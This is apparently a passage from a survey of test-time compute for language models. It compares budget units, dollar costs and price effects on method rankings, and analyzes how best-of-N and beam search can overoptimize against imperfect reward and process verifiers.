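*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the budget units of eleven earlier studies. Four of these, by Wang, Snell, Wu and Singhi and their respective colleagues, are discussed above. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) and *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examine models that reason at length. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) and *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*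 (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) examine agents. The other three are *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024), *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) and *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Tasks | Budget unit | Selection calls charged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | Math | Samples, FLOPs | No |
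| Wu and colleagues | Math, code | FLOPs | No |
| Wang, Jain and colleagues | Math, other | Tokens, dollars | Yes |
| Chen, Davis and colleagues | Other | Calls | No |
| Singhi and colleagues | Math, other | FLOPs | Yes |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Math | Tokens | No such calls |
| Zeng, Cheng and colleagues | Math, other | Tokens | No such calls |
| Stroebl and colleagues | Code | Samples | No such calls |
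| Kapoor and colleagues | Agent tasks | Dollars | No such calls |
| Li and colleagues | Agent tasks, math | Samples, tokens | No |
| Balachandran and colleagues | Math, other | Tokens, calls | No |

Seven of the eleven papers used model calls to select answers, but only two counted those calls toward the budget. Only two measured cost in money. The "No" for Snell and colleagues applies to their generation budget, not to the FLOP comparison in their 2025 version.

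### The budget rule of SELF-POT

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, SELF-POT, that charges every call in dollars, including calls for selection and critique. It has 350 tasks: 60 competition math problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps, and 30 command-line tasks. Five cheaper models attempted the tasks with and without extra computation. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger, more expensive Anthropic model, attempted each task once as a reference.

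The rule starts from an allowance B, the largest number of output tokens a model may use for a single answer, including its reasoning. B is 131,072 tokens in mathematics and programming, and 393,216 in agent tasks. Each method may use one, two or four times B in total:

| Method | Generation | Selection or feedback | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | One answer | None | B |
| Parallel@2 | Two answers | Vote in math, public test examples in programming | 2B |
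| Parallel@4 | Three answers | The same model reads all three and picks one | 4B |
| Revise@4 | One answer, then a revision if needed | The same model criticizes the first answer | 4B |

In agent tasks, an action can permanently change the environment, so the parallel methods draft several plans and choose one to carry out.

### Caps and realized costs

Methods often generate far fewer tokens than their cap allows. Parallel@4 and Revise@4 have the same cap of 524,288 tokens in mathematics. At the peak price of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the five lower-priced models, that much output would cost $0.63. On average, Parallel@4 cost $0.176 per problem and Revise@4 cost $0.096. Revise@4 can end early because the model returns its first answer if the critique finds nothing wrong, while Parallel@4 always generates three answers and a judgment.

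Whether Revise or Parallel ranks higher here depends on whether we match them by cap or by cost. At equal caps, Revise@4 answered 48 of 60 problems correctly and Parallel@4 answered 52. Parallel@2, which cost $0.098, nearly the same as Revise@4, answered 47. A one-problem lead is too small to establish that revision is better, but Revise@4 cost much less than Parallel@4, and a comparison at equal caps leaves out that difference.

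A strategy capped at four times the allowance can still cost more than four times as much as a single answer. With Flash on programming, Parallel@4 cost 5.8 times as much as Direct. A single answer cost $0.013, which buys at most about 11,000 output tokens, or 8% of the allowance, so every stage could use more tokens than that. The three answers together cost $0.039, and judging them cost almost as much, $0.038.

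A very low cost can be a sign of failure. On the app workflows, the cost of running the model MiniMax M2.5 fell from $0.094 per task with Direct to $0.001 with Parallel@2 because a planning or selection stage failed in 159 of 160 tasks. Accuracy fell from 11.9% to 0.6%. Dividing cost by the number of solved tasks only partly corrects for this. On the command-line tasks, Flash cost about $3 per solved task and Opus about $4.50, but Flash solved only 3 of the 30 and Opus solved 13.

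### What the judge added in programming

The five models made 500 programming submissions with each method, one per model on each problem. With Direct, 419 were correct, compared with 376 for Parallel@4, which uses three candidates and a judge, a drop of 8.6 percentage points.

The loss came after generation. At least one candidate was correct in 457 cases, but the system failed to submit a correct one in 81 of them. In 64 of those 81, the system had no valid choice from the judge, so under the original rule it submitted nothing. In 359 cases every candidate was correct, so any choice would have been correct, but the system submitted a correct program in only 315 of them.

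Yang and colleagues then applied other selection rules to the same saved candidates. One rule keeps the judge but submits the first nonempty candidate whenever the judge returns nothing usable. Another drops the judge and runs each program on the public examples, the sample inputs and outputs that come with the problem. The costs below are averages over the five models, weighted equally:

| Selection rule | Correct, of 500 | API cost per task |
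|---|---|---|
| Direct, one answer | 419 | $0.040 |
| Three answers, judge | 376 | $0.157 |
| Three answers, judge, with a fallback candidate | 437 | $0.157 |
| Two answers, public examples | 448 | $0.081 |
| Three answers, public examples | 453 | $0.118 |
| Three answers, public examples, judge for ties only | 452 | $0.153 |

Keeping a candidate when a verdict is missing turns the loss of 8.6 points into a gain of 3.6 at the same cost. Changing the unit of compute could not have done this, because the original version was both more expensive and less accurate than a single answer. A comparison of search methods can therefore depend at least as much on how the software handles a missing verdict as on how it counts compute.

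Selecting by public examples gave 77 more correct submissions than the judge and cost between 12% (with GPT-OSS-120B) and 49% (with Flash) less. Counting only samples would not show that saving, since both rules use three answers. Part of the advantage came from choosing better answers, not just from always returning one. In the 98 cases with both correct and incorrect candidates, public examples produced 94 correct submissions, compared with 78 for the judge with a fallback.

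The dollar figures leave out the cost of running the programs, which took 3,299 seconds of worker time in total. Even at a dollar an hour, that would add less than a dollar to the roughly $59 spent on the candidates. The third candidate added five correct submissions for about $19, or nearly $4 each, while the first two cost about 9 cents per correct submission.

A buyer would have had little reason to use any of these searches. Flash solved 99 of the 100 programming problems with one answer each, at $0.013 per problem. Three answers and public examples raised GLM-5 from 66 to 87, but at $0.306 per problem, more than 20 times the cost of Flash. Opus solved 93 at $0.028 per problem. The grading software lacked numpy, a common numerical library, and installing it raised Opus's score to 99.

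### Listed prices and actual bills

A price per token doesn't tell a buyer what an answer will cost. These are the results for single answers to the math problems:

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Cost per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20.00 | $0.103 | 95.0% |
| GLM-5 | $3.20 | $0.175 | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1.20 | $0.051 | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | $1.20 | $0.048 | 51.7% |
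| MiniMax M2.5 | $1.20 | $0.038 | 41.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.62 | $0.026 | 53.3% |

Opus's output price is about 17 times Flash's, but its answers cost only twice as much. If output made up nearly all of the cost, Flash wrote about 42,000 tokens per problem and Opus about 5,000. GLM-5's price per output token is less than a sixth of Opus's, but its answers cost 70% more.

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks. In 21.8% of the 252 pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower listed price had the higher total cost. Gemini 3 Flash had a listed price 78% below that of GPT-5.2 but cost 22% more across all the tasks. The main cause of these reversals was the number of reasoning tokens each model used before answering, and excluding their cost removed 70% of the reversals. Reasoning length also varied by a factor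 of up to 9.7 between repeated runs of the same query, so the average cost over many questions is much more reliable than the cost of any single search.

### A ranking that changes with the hour

In mathematics, the price of Flash determines whether some searches are worth considering. Yang and colleagues calculated costs at DeepSeek's peak price and at half that price. The row for voting applies a majority vote to the three answers the judge had seen:

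| System | Correct, of 60 | Cost at peak price | Cost at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, one answer | 46 | $0.051 | $0.026 |
| Flash, critique and revision | 48 | $0.096 | $0.048 |
| Flash, three answers, vote | 50 | $0.144 | $0.072 |
| Flash, three answers, judge | 52 | $0.176 | $0.088 |
| Opus 5.5, one answer | 57 | $0.103 | $0.103 |

At the peak price, Opus is cheaper and more accurate than either Flash search with three answers, so someone who cares only about cost and accuracy has no reason to choose either search. At half price, both searches cost less than Opus and become reasonable options for someone with a tight budget. The models, answers and number of tokens are the same in both columns. Voting becomes cheaper than Opus once Flash's price falls by 28%, and the judge becomes cheaper once Flash's price falls by 41%.

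DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* sets off-peak rates at half the peak rates. For the Flash model that preceded V4.1, it listed peak hours as seven hours a day, Monday to Friday, so the lower price applied for 133 of the week's 168 hours. Yang and colleagues used the peak price as their standard, although most of their calls to DeepSeek ran off-peak.

A search can cost less than Opus and still be poor value. At half price, replacing the vote with the judge buys two more correct answers for about $0.96 over the 60 problems, or 48 cents each. Moving from the judge to Opus buys five more for about $0.92, or 18 cents each, so anyone willing to pay for the judge would probably do better to pay for Opus. The judge's advantage over voting is also uncertain. Across all five models, the judge with a fallback got 186 of 292 problems right and voting got 182, a difference that could easily be chance, and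 voting cost 12 to 21% less.

Prices change over longer periods too. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reported that the output price of V4-Flash would rise on August 16 from $0.28 per million tokens to $1.32 at peak hours. At the earlier rate, three V4.1 Flash answers and a judge would have cost about $0.04 per problem, well under half the cost of Opus. Anthropic priced Opus 5.5 at 20% less per token than Opus 5. At Opus 5's rates, the same Opus answers would have cost about $0.129, still less than either three-answer search at Flash's peak price.

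A ranking of methods that all use the same model stays the same if the provider raises input and output prices by the same percentage, because every method's cost rises by that percentage. All the Flash rows above, for example, keep their order when the price halves. A price change can reorder methods only when they use different models, or when input and output prices change by different percentages and the methods differ in their ratio of input to output tokens. Money is therefore riskiest as a unit for comparing a search with a small model to a single answer from a large one, which is also the comparison that most needs it.

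### Fixing the prices

*FEval-TTC* (Rumiantsev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes fixing the prices so that price changes don't affect published comparisons. It provides 40 recorded answers per question from each of twelve models, and three from a thirteenth, on sixteen sets of math and commonsense questions. Researchers test a method on these recordings instead of calling the models, which can shorten an experiment from seven hours to seconds. The cost is calculated with the formula at the start of this section and the prices of June 2, 2025. This calculation ignores discounts for cached text and charges for a prompt once, however many answers the model generates from it.

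Because this system fixes its prices, two studies that use it years apart will assign the same dollar cost to the same method. This matters most for methods that combine models, for example by trying a cheaper one first and sending only difficult questions to a more expensive one. But the dollar costs gradually stop matching what anyone actually pays. The recordings also contain only complete answers, so they suit voting and best-of-N but not beam search.

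A comparison that uses fixed prices can still leave out the cost of selecting an answer. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, Rumiantsev and colleagues report a cost of $1.76 for 20 answers from Mixtral 8x22B, both with majority voting (78.7% accuracy) and with best-of-N (60.6%). Best-of-N has to score the answers, so the equal figures mean that scoring added nothing to the reported cost. If the scores came from a separate model, the true cost of best-of-N would be higher.

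*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argues that developers choosing a product need dollar costs, and that evaluations should also publish input and output token counts so that readers can recalculate the costs at current prices. A search would need separate counts for each model and for cached input. In Yang and colleagues' accounts, Flash costs $0.30 per million tokens of new input and $0.006 for cached input, a fiftieth as much. In the ten-step example near the beginning, beam search with an uncached PRM read 88,000 tokens. At these prices, that input would cost 2.6 cents, or about half a cent if 72,000 of the tokens came from the cache.

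Recalculating a cost from recorded token counts works only if the same request still buys the same service. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026), DeepSeek announced that from September 14 it would answer requests for V4 Pro with V4.1 Flash, at Flash's prices. Token counts recorded for V4 Pro therefore can't be used to predict what those requests would cost after the switch.

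Request settings may also affect the price of a call. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) sent 30 competition problems to Claude Sonnet 5, five times with the reasoning effort set to high and five times with the setting left out. The documentation gives high as the default, so the two requests should be equivalent. The explicit version cost 15% more per call ($0.080 against $0.070), with no detectable difference in accuracy. Moon always queued the explicit request first, so the order might explain some of the gap. Moon recommends treating the model, its settings, the price schedule and the date together as what a buyer pays for.

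## Where overoptimization appears on each scale

For a single method, changing the unit of compute moves the start of a downturn along the axis but normally can't create or remove it. When two methods are compared, changing the unit can also reverse which one turns down first. Suppose that, in the ten-step example, beam search starts to lose accuracy beyond 16 candidates and best-of-N beyond 40 answers. In samples, beam search turns down first. But if the PRM has no cache, beam search with 16 candidates takes as many FLOPs as best-of-52, so in FLOPs best-of-N turns down first. Best-of-N also turns down first in verifier queries, at 40 queries compared with 160 for beam search. A user can learn from each ordering which method stops improving on the smaller budget in that unit, but not which method exploits the verifier more.

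Even within a single method, tokens don't always rise with the number of candidates. Best-of-N writes every answer in full, so its token count keeps growing. Beam search stops when its surviving solutions end, so a preference for short solutions can also shorten the search. Some of the heavily searched solutions that Snell and colleagues found had only one or two steps. Suppose a search with 64 candidates runs for ten steps of 100 tokens, and one with 256 candidates runs for only two. The first generates 64,000 tokens and the second 51,200. If the second is also less accurate, a plot against tokens puts the worse result to the left of the better one, and accuracy appears to rise with compute. FLOPs and running time can mislead in the same way, since both depend on the amount of text. Plotting accuracy against the number of candidates, which the experimenter sets in advance, avoids the problem.

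### How far selection moves the answers

Researchers who study overoptimization often replace compute with a measure of how strongly a method selects. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answers a search returns and the answers the generator writes:

KL = Σ q(y) · log[q(y)/p(y)].

Here p(y) is the probability that the generator produces answer y, q(y) is the probability that the search returns it, and the sum runs over all possible answers. KL is zero if the search returns every answer as often as the generator produces it. The result is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose a search keeps sampling until it finds an answer that the verifier ranks in the top sixteenth of the generator's output. It returns each of those answers 16 times as often as the generator produces it, so its KL divergence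 is log₂ 16, or 4 bits.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this measure in an early study of GPT-3 models. The verifiers were reward models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by the proxy's score and measured quality by the gold score.

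For best-of-n they calculated KL as

log n − (n − 1)/n nats.

This gives 1.84 nats for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. They compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which changes the generator's parameters so that it writes higher-scoring answers. With d for the square root of KL, the gain in gold score closely followed these two curves:

- best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

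The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β the damage from the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The shape of this curve depends strongly on the scale. By the formula, best-of-n reaches its highest quality at d = α/(2β) and loses its whole gain at d = α/β, where the KL is four times as large. If the peak is at 4 nats, reaching it takes about 150 answers, and the gain falls to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million answers. The fall is three times as long as the rise on the KL axis but about 160,000 times as long on the sample axis, so a real system might never reach the end of it. Gao and colleagues also found that generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, and therefore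 at about the same number of answers. The larger generator would need about five times as many generation FLOPs to reach its peak.

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is unsuitable for comparing amounts of optimization across methods. At the same KL, reinforcement learning had improved the answers less than best-of-n and had also overoptimized less. Training can change a model's output in ways that add to the KL without affecting the proxy score or the gold score. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. They left beam search for later work.

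The formula for best-of-n is also only an upper limit, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their simplest example is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which the verifier prefers. However many samples it draws, best-of-n can at most double the frequency of the preferred output, so the KL never exceeds 1 bit. The formula gives 2.65 bits at n = 16 and keeps growing as n increases. It is accurate as long as the generator is unlikely to write the same answer twice among its n samples. That usually holds for long solutions to math problems, but not for answers to a question like "What is the capital of France?"

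A low KL limits how much selection can help. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use a standard inequality to show that, if true quality runs from 0 to 1, its average can't rise by more than √(KL/2), with KL in nats. Best-of-4 can therefore add at most 0.56. From about 19 answers on, the limit is 1 or more, so it no longer restricts the possible gain.

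Aminian and colleagues also study a softer version of best-of-N, which draws its final answer at random from the N candidates and gives higher-scoring ones a better chance. Depending on how strongly it favors high scores, this method can behave like ordinary best-of-N or like a single sample with a KL of zero. It uses the same number of samples, tokens and FLOPs in both cases. In their experiments, the softer version reduced overoptimization, especially when the verifier was poor.

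### Equal tokens allow unequal selection

Best-of-N and beam search can also differ greatly in selection at equal tokens. The following derivation is not from a published study. It gives an upper bound on KL for each search in the ten-step example:

1. Imagine the tree the search would have produced if it had pruned nothing and continued every candidate. Call the number of complete answers in it K.
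2. Taken alone, each of these answers is an ordinary sample from the generator.
3. The chance that a particular answer y is somewhere in the tree is therefore at most K · p(y).
4. The search returns one of the K answers, so q(y) is also at most K · p(y).
5. The ratio q(y)/p(y) never exceeds K, so the KL divergence is at most log₂ K bits.

For best-of-16, K is 16 and the bound is 4 bits. Beam search starts with 16 first steps, and the unpruned tree would branch four ways at each of the nine steps that follow. That makes 16 × 4⁹ = 4,194,304 complete answers, and a bound of 22 bits. The table adds versions of beam search that let each candidate run for several steps before they score it, and a search that keeps only the best of 16 candidates at every step:

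| Search | Generated tokens | Verifier queries | Answers in unpruned tree | Upper bound on KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16,000 | 16 | 16 | 4 bits |
| Beam search, selecting every 5 steps | 16,000 | 32 | 64 | 6 bits |
| Beam search, selecting every 2 steps | 16,000 | 80 | 4,096 | 12 bits |
| Beam search, selecting every step | 16,000 | 160 | 4,194,304 | 22 bits |
| The same with lookahead, k = 3 | 54,400 | 160 | 4,194,304 | 22 bits |
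| Best of 16 at every step, keeping one | 16,000 | 160 | about 10¹² | 40 bits |

Five of the six searches generate the same number of tokens, but their bounds range from 4 to 40 bits. Among the beam searches, the bound grows with the number of verifier queries because the search selects again after each round of queries. Lookahead more than triples the tokens but leaves the bound unchanged. It discards its extensions, so they can change which answer the search picks but add no answers to the tree. If lookahead exploits the PRM more than beam search does, the reason must be the scores it uses to select.

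The bounds limit how often a search can return a rare answer. If one answer in 100,000 contains a flaw that the PRM wrongly scores highly, best-of-16 can return such answers at most 16 times in 100,000, while the bound for beam search allows any frequency up to 100%. The same applies to correct answers. If the generator solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-16 can solve it at most 1.6% of the time, while the bound for beam search again allows up to 100%. This may help explain why beam search gained on harder questions in the PaLM experiment and lost on easy ones.

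The actual KL can be far below these bounds, though. If the PRM's scores were random, every search in the table would return the generator's ordinary answers and have a KL of zero. The bound for beam search also doesn't account for pruning, which probably keeps the true figure well below 22 bits. Beirami and colleagues proved a tighter bound that applies to the last row. When a search keeps one candidate per round, its KL is at most the number of rounds times the best-of-n formula. For ten rounds with 16 candidates, the bound is 26.5 bits instead of 40, still ten times the formula's value for best-of-16.

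*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) examines the possible gains and losses from selecting at every step. It considers methods that sample until the output follows a desired distribution. If that distribution makes some complete answers 2ᴴ times as likely as the generator does, where H is the number of steps, a method that checks only complete answers may need about 2ᴴ of them. A method that checks every step may need only about two proposals per step. With ten steps, that is about 1,000 complete answers compared with 20 single-step proposals.

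This advantage depends on an accurate verifier, because small errors add up over a long answer. In one example from Rohatgi and colleagues, two letters should be equally common at every step, but the verifier slightly overrates any text that ends in the first letter. If it overrates that text by 10%, the first letter appears 52.4% of the time. After 400 steps, it appears about 210 times on average instead of 200, a shift of nearly one standard deviation. They propose a search that sometimes erases its latest step, and they prove that this keeps the damage from growing with length for a broad class of verifier errors.

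### A limit on candidates per selection

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, try to calculate how wide a beam search should be. In their model, n candidates compete at one step. One is correct, and its true quality is higher than that of the others by a gap D. The verifier adds random noise to each candidate's score, with the same standard deviation s for all of them. The best score among n − 1 wrong candidates is then higher than their true quality by about s · √(2 ln(n − 1)), because the maximum picks out the luckiest one. Setting this bonus equal to D gives a limit of

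n = 1 + exp(D²/2s²).

According to Dalal and colleagues, a wider search should help up to this number and may do harm beyond it. They call the limit cautious because a real pool may contain several correct candidates and beam search keeps more than one.

The limit applies to candidates per selection, and its value as a beam width depends on how the search branches. In the experiments of Dalal and colleagues, a search of width k generates k continuations of each of its k partial solutions, so width 4 means 16 candidates. Many other searches use a fixed number of continuations:

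| D/s | Limit on candidates | Width if each branch has as many continuations as the width | Width if each branch has 4 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 | 22 |
| 4 | 2,981 | 54 | 745 |

For the experiments they used MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, and compared two ways of scoring steps. One was a PRM called Math-Shepherd. The other was perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the generator itself, so the search favored steps that the generator found likely. These are the success rates:

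| Generator, scorer | 1 candidate (width 1) | 4 (width 2) | 9 (width 3) | 16 (width 4) | Change from width 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% | −5.4 |
| Mistral-7B, perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PRM | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% | +3.4 |
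| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B, PRM | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% | +8.9 |

At width 4, perplexity scoring lowered Llama's results by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9, while PRM scoring raised results by 3.4 to 8.9 points. Standard errors at width 4 reach 3.7 points, so the individual changes are uncertain, but the difference between the two scorers appears with all three generators.

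The study has no best-of-N baseline, so it can't show that PRM-guided beam search was a good use of the samples. It also describes a search of width 4 as four times the effort of a single sample. Under Snell and colleagues' rule, 16 candidates per step count as 16 samples, so the fair comparison would be with best-of-16, or with about best-of-52 if the PRM has no cache and solutions have ten steps. Going from one candidate to four added 2.1 to 8.5 points, while going from four to 16 added only 0.4 to 2.0.

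The results don't test the formula closely either. Dalal and colleagues didn't measure D or s, which they write are not directly observable. They infer that the limit is width 1 for perplexity, because wider search didn't help, and at least 4 for the PRM, because it did. Accuracy with the PRM was highest at the largest width they tried, so they found no turning point for it. Testing larger widths would have been slow, since one subject with one random seed already took about a week on a single graphics processor at width 4.

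Dalal and colleagues also looked at 25 questions that Mistral got right at width 1 and wrong at width 4, and found that the wrong answers consistently had better perplexity scores. That is weak evidence of exploitation, because a wider search tends to find higher-scoring answers whether or not they are right. More usefully, the top two candidates scored within 0.1 of each other in 44.3% of 2,770 selections on biology questions, and anyone can check for such narrow margins without knowing the correct answers. The researchers suggest comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small set of questions before running a wider search.

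### Noise at every step and a remedy

Dalal and colleagues' limit covers a single selection, but a beam search makes many. Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyze the whole sequence of selections in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer. A search that keeps one candidate per step fails as soon as a nonviable candidate gets the highest score, and they derive a minimum probability of this failure.

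Suppose no viable candidate has an advantage of more than one standard deviation of the noise. Joo and Klabjan's formula then gives a chance of failure of at least 14% with 4 viable candidates and 12 nonviable ones, and at least 49% with 1 viable candidate and 15 nonviable ones. The same verifier is therefore riskier to use with a weak generator. If each of ten steps has at least a 14% chance of failure, the search stays viable to the end at most 22% of the time. Joo and Klabjan assume that the noise shrinks at later steps, when the final answer is closer. A wider beam lowers the risk, because several nonviable candidates have to beat all the viable ones before the search fails.

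Their remedy, maximin search, changes only the rule for keeping candidates. Ordinary beam search keeps the set with the highest total score. Maximin search keeps the set with the highest value of

total score − B · √(sum of similarities).

The sum runs over all ordered pairs in the set, including each candidate paired with itself. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and comes from the PRM's internal representation of the text. The constant B represents how wrong the PRM might be, and the method sets it from how much the PRM's scores vary between steps. Two identical candidates have a similarity sum of 4 and a penalty of 2B. Two completely different ones have a sum of 2 and a penalty of 1.41B, so the search picks them even if their total score is up to 0.59B lower. This makes the search less likely to fill the beam with copies of one line of reasoning that the PRM overrates.

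The budget N in the experiments is the largest number of solutions in progress at once. The PRM-guided searches keep N/4 partial solutions and generate four continuations of each, which is nearly the same rule as Snell and colleagues used. The PRM had 1.5 billion parameters, as did one of the generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Some of the results are:

| Generator | Test | N | Best-of-N | PRM-guided beam search | Maximin search |
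|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 16 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 64 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GSM8K | 16 | 89.3% | 88.9% | 89.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GSM8K | 64 | 89.6% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH | 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
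| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH | 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Maximin search beat best-of-N in every row, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. Joo and Klabjan report an average improvement of 17 to 35% over ordinary PRM-guided beam search, but the relative gains in their full results average about 3 to 28%, depending on the generator and budget. Most of the gain comes from AIME, where a few more solved problems make a large relative difference. With Qwen and N = 16, for example, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, or from 8 to 15 correct answers in 90 attempts.

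The new rule adds 0.27% to the running time of the ordinary beam search at N = 16. The comparison with best-of-N still depends on whether the PRM has a cache. Without a cache, and with ten steps per solution, maximin search with Qwen at N = 16 takes as many FLOPs as best-of-52. On MATH, maximin search scored 76.8%, the same as best-of-64. With a cache, it would keep most of its advantage.

Ordinary PRM-guided beam search was more accurate at N = 64 than at N = 16 with both generators on all four tests, so these experiments don't show overoptimization in the sense of true quality falling as the search grows. Beam search was often less accurate than best-of-N at the same budget, which is a good reason to look for a better rule but is a separate problem from overoptimization.

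### Whether the errors are independent

Both papers assume that the noise in one candidate's score is independent of the noise in another's. This simplifies the mathematics but doesn't by itself explain why quality would fall. Gao and colleagues considered the case where true quality and noise are independent and both normally distributed. Expected true quality then rises linearly with the score. If the two have equal variance, each additional point of score raises expected quality by half a point. Selection improves quality by less than it raises the score, but more selection never makes the answers worse. Since their own curves did fall, they concluded that something else was responsible, most likely the reward model's failure on answers unlike those it was trained on.

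The limit in Dalal and colleagues' model comes from another assumption, that the pool always contains exactly one correct candidate, so the share of correct candidates shrinks as the pool grows. Even at the limit, search does well within this model. With 16 candidates and D/s = 2.33, the correct candidate gets the highest score about 70% of the time, while a random pick would be correct 6% of the time. If the share of correct candidates stays fixed as the pool grows, the top-scoring candidate becomes more likely to be correct. Likewise, in Joo and Klabjan's formula, going from 4 viable candidates in 16 to 16 in 64 lowers the minimum chance of failure from 14% to about 9%.

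Verifiers that only accept or reject also make errors that limit quality without reversing it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) studies a system that returns a random accepted answer. If an answer has probability a of being both correct and accepted, and probability s of being accepted at all, the success rate after N answers is

(a/s) · [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

This rises toward a ceiling of a/s and never falls. The system behaves almost as if the verifier were perfect when budgets are small, because it has little chance to accept a wrong answer.

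A shared error can produce a real downturn without any noise. Suppose a generator answers a question correctly half the time, and the verifier gives those answers a score of 1. One answer in 100 is wrong but contains a pattern that the verifier scores at 2, and the remaining 49% are wrong and score 0. Best-of-N then returns a correct answer with these probabilities:

| N | 1 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
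|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 90% | 93% | 85% | 53% | 8% |

The average score keeps rising the whole time, from 0.52 toward 2.

Real verifiers probably make many errors of this kind. Dalal and colleagues argue that the noise is independent "by construction" because the generator samples each candidate separately and the scorer scores each one in a separate pass. But a scorer that reads the same text twice gives the same score, so its errors depend on what the text says. Continuations of the same partial solution share most of their text, and the perplexity score covers all of it, including the question, so the errors in their scores are likely to be similar.

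The effect of this similarity depends on which candidates share the error. An error common to all candidates cancels out when they are compared. If half of the noise variance is common to all, the limit at D/s = 2.33 rises from 16 candidates to about 230 under Dalal and colleagues' formula. If only the wrong candidates share a bonus, and it is worth half the quality gap, the limit drops to about 3. If the bonus is larger than the gap, the verifier scores those wrong candidates higher than the correct ones even without noise, as in the example with N = 256. The losses with perplexity scoring could have come from such a bonus, for instance for fluent or repetitive steps, but the study doesn't separate this effect from random noise.

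*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that a verifier's errors were correlated across answers that Qwen2.5 models wrote to the same prompt. The study doesn't rule out that differences in difficulty between prompts explain part of this correlation. Asking a judge again may not help much. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that a judge fooled by an answer once tends to be fooled again, and that other judges tend to make the same mistake.

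Joo and Klabjan partly recognize the problem. They derive the risk of failure by assuming independent noise, but their remedy assumes the opposite, that a PRM makes similar errors on similar text. They nevertheless tested the remedy by adding independent noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH problems. With noise of standard deviation 1, accuracy fell by a relative 12.7% for ordinary beam search and 1.4% for maximin search. This shows that maximin search tolerates random errors, but not how well it handles the shared errors it was built for. A closer test would add a bonus to every step that contains a particular phrase, since some padded solutions in the PaLM experiment kept earning high scores by repeating lines like "And we're done!"
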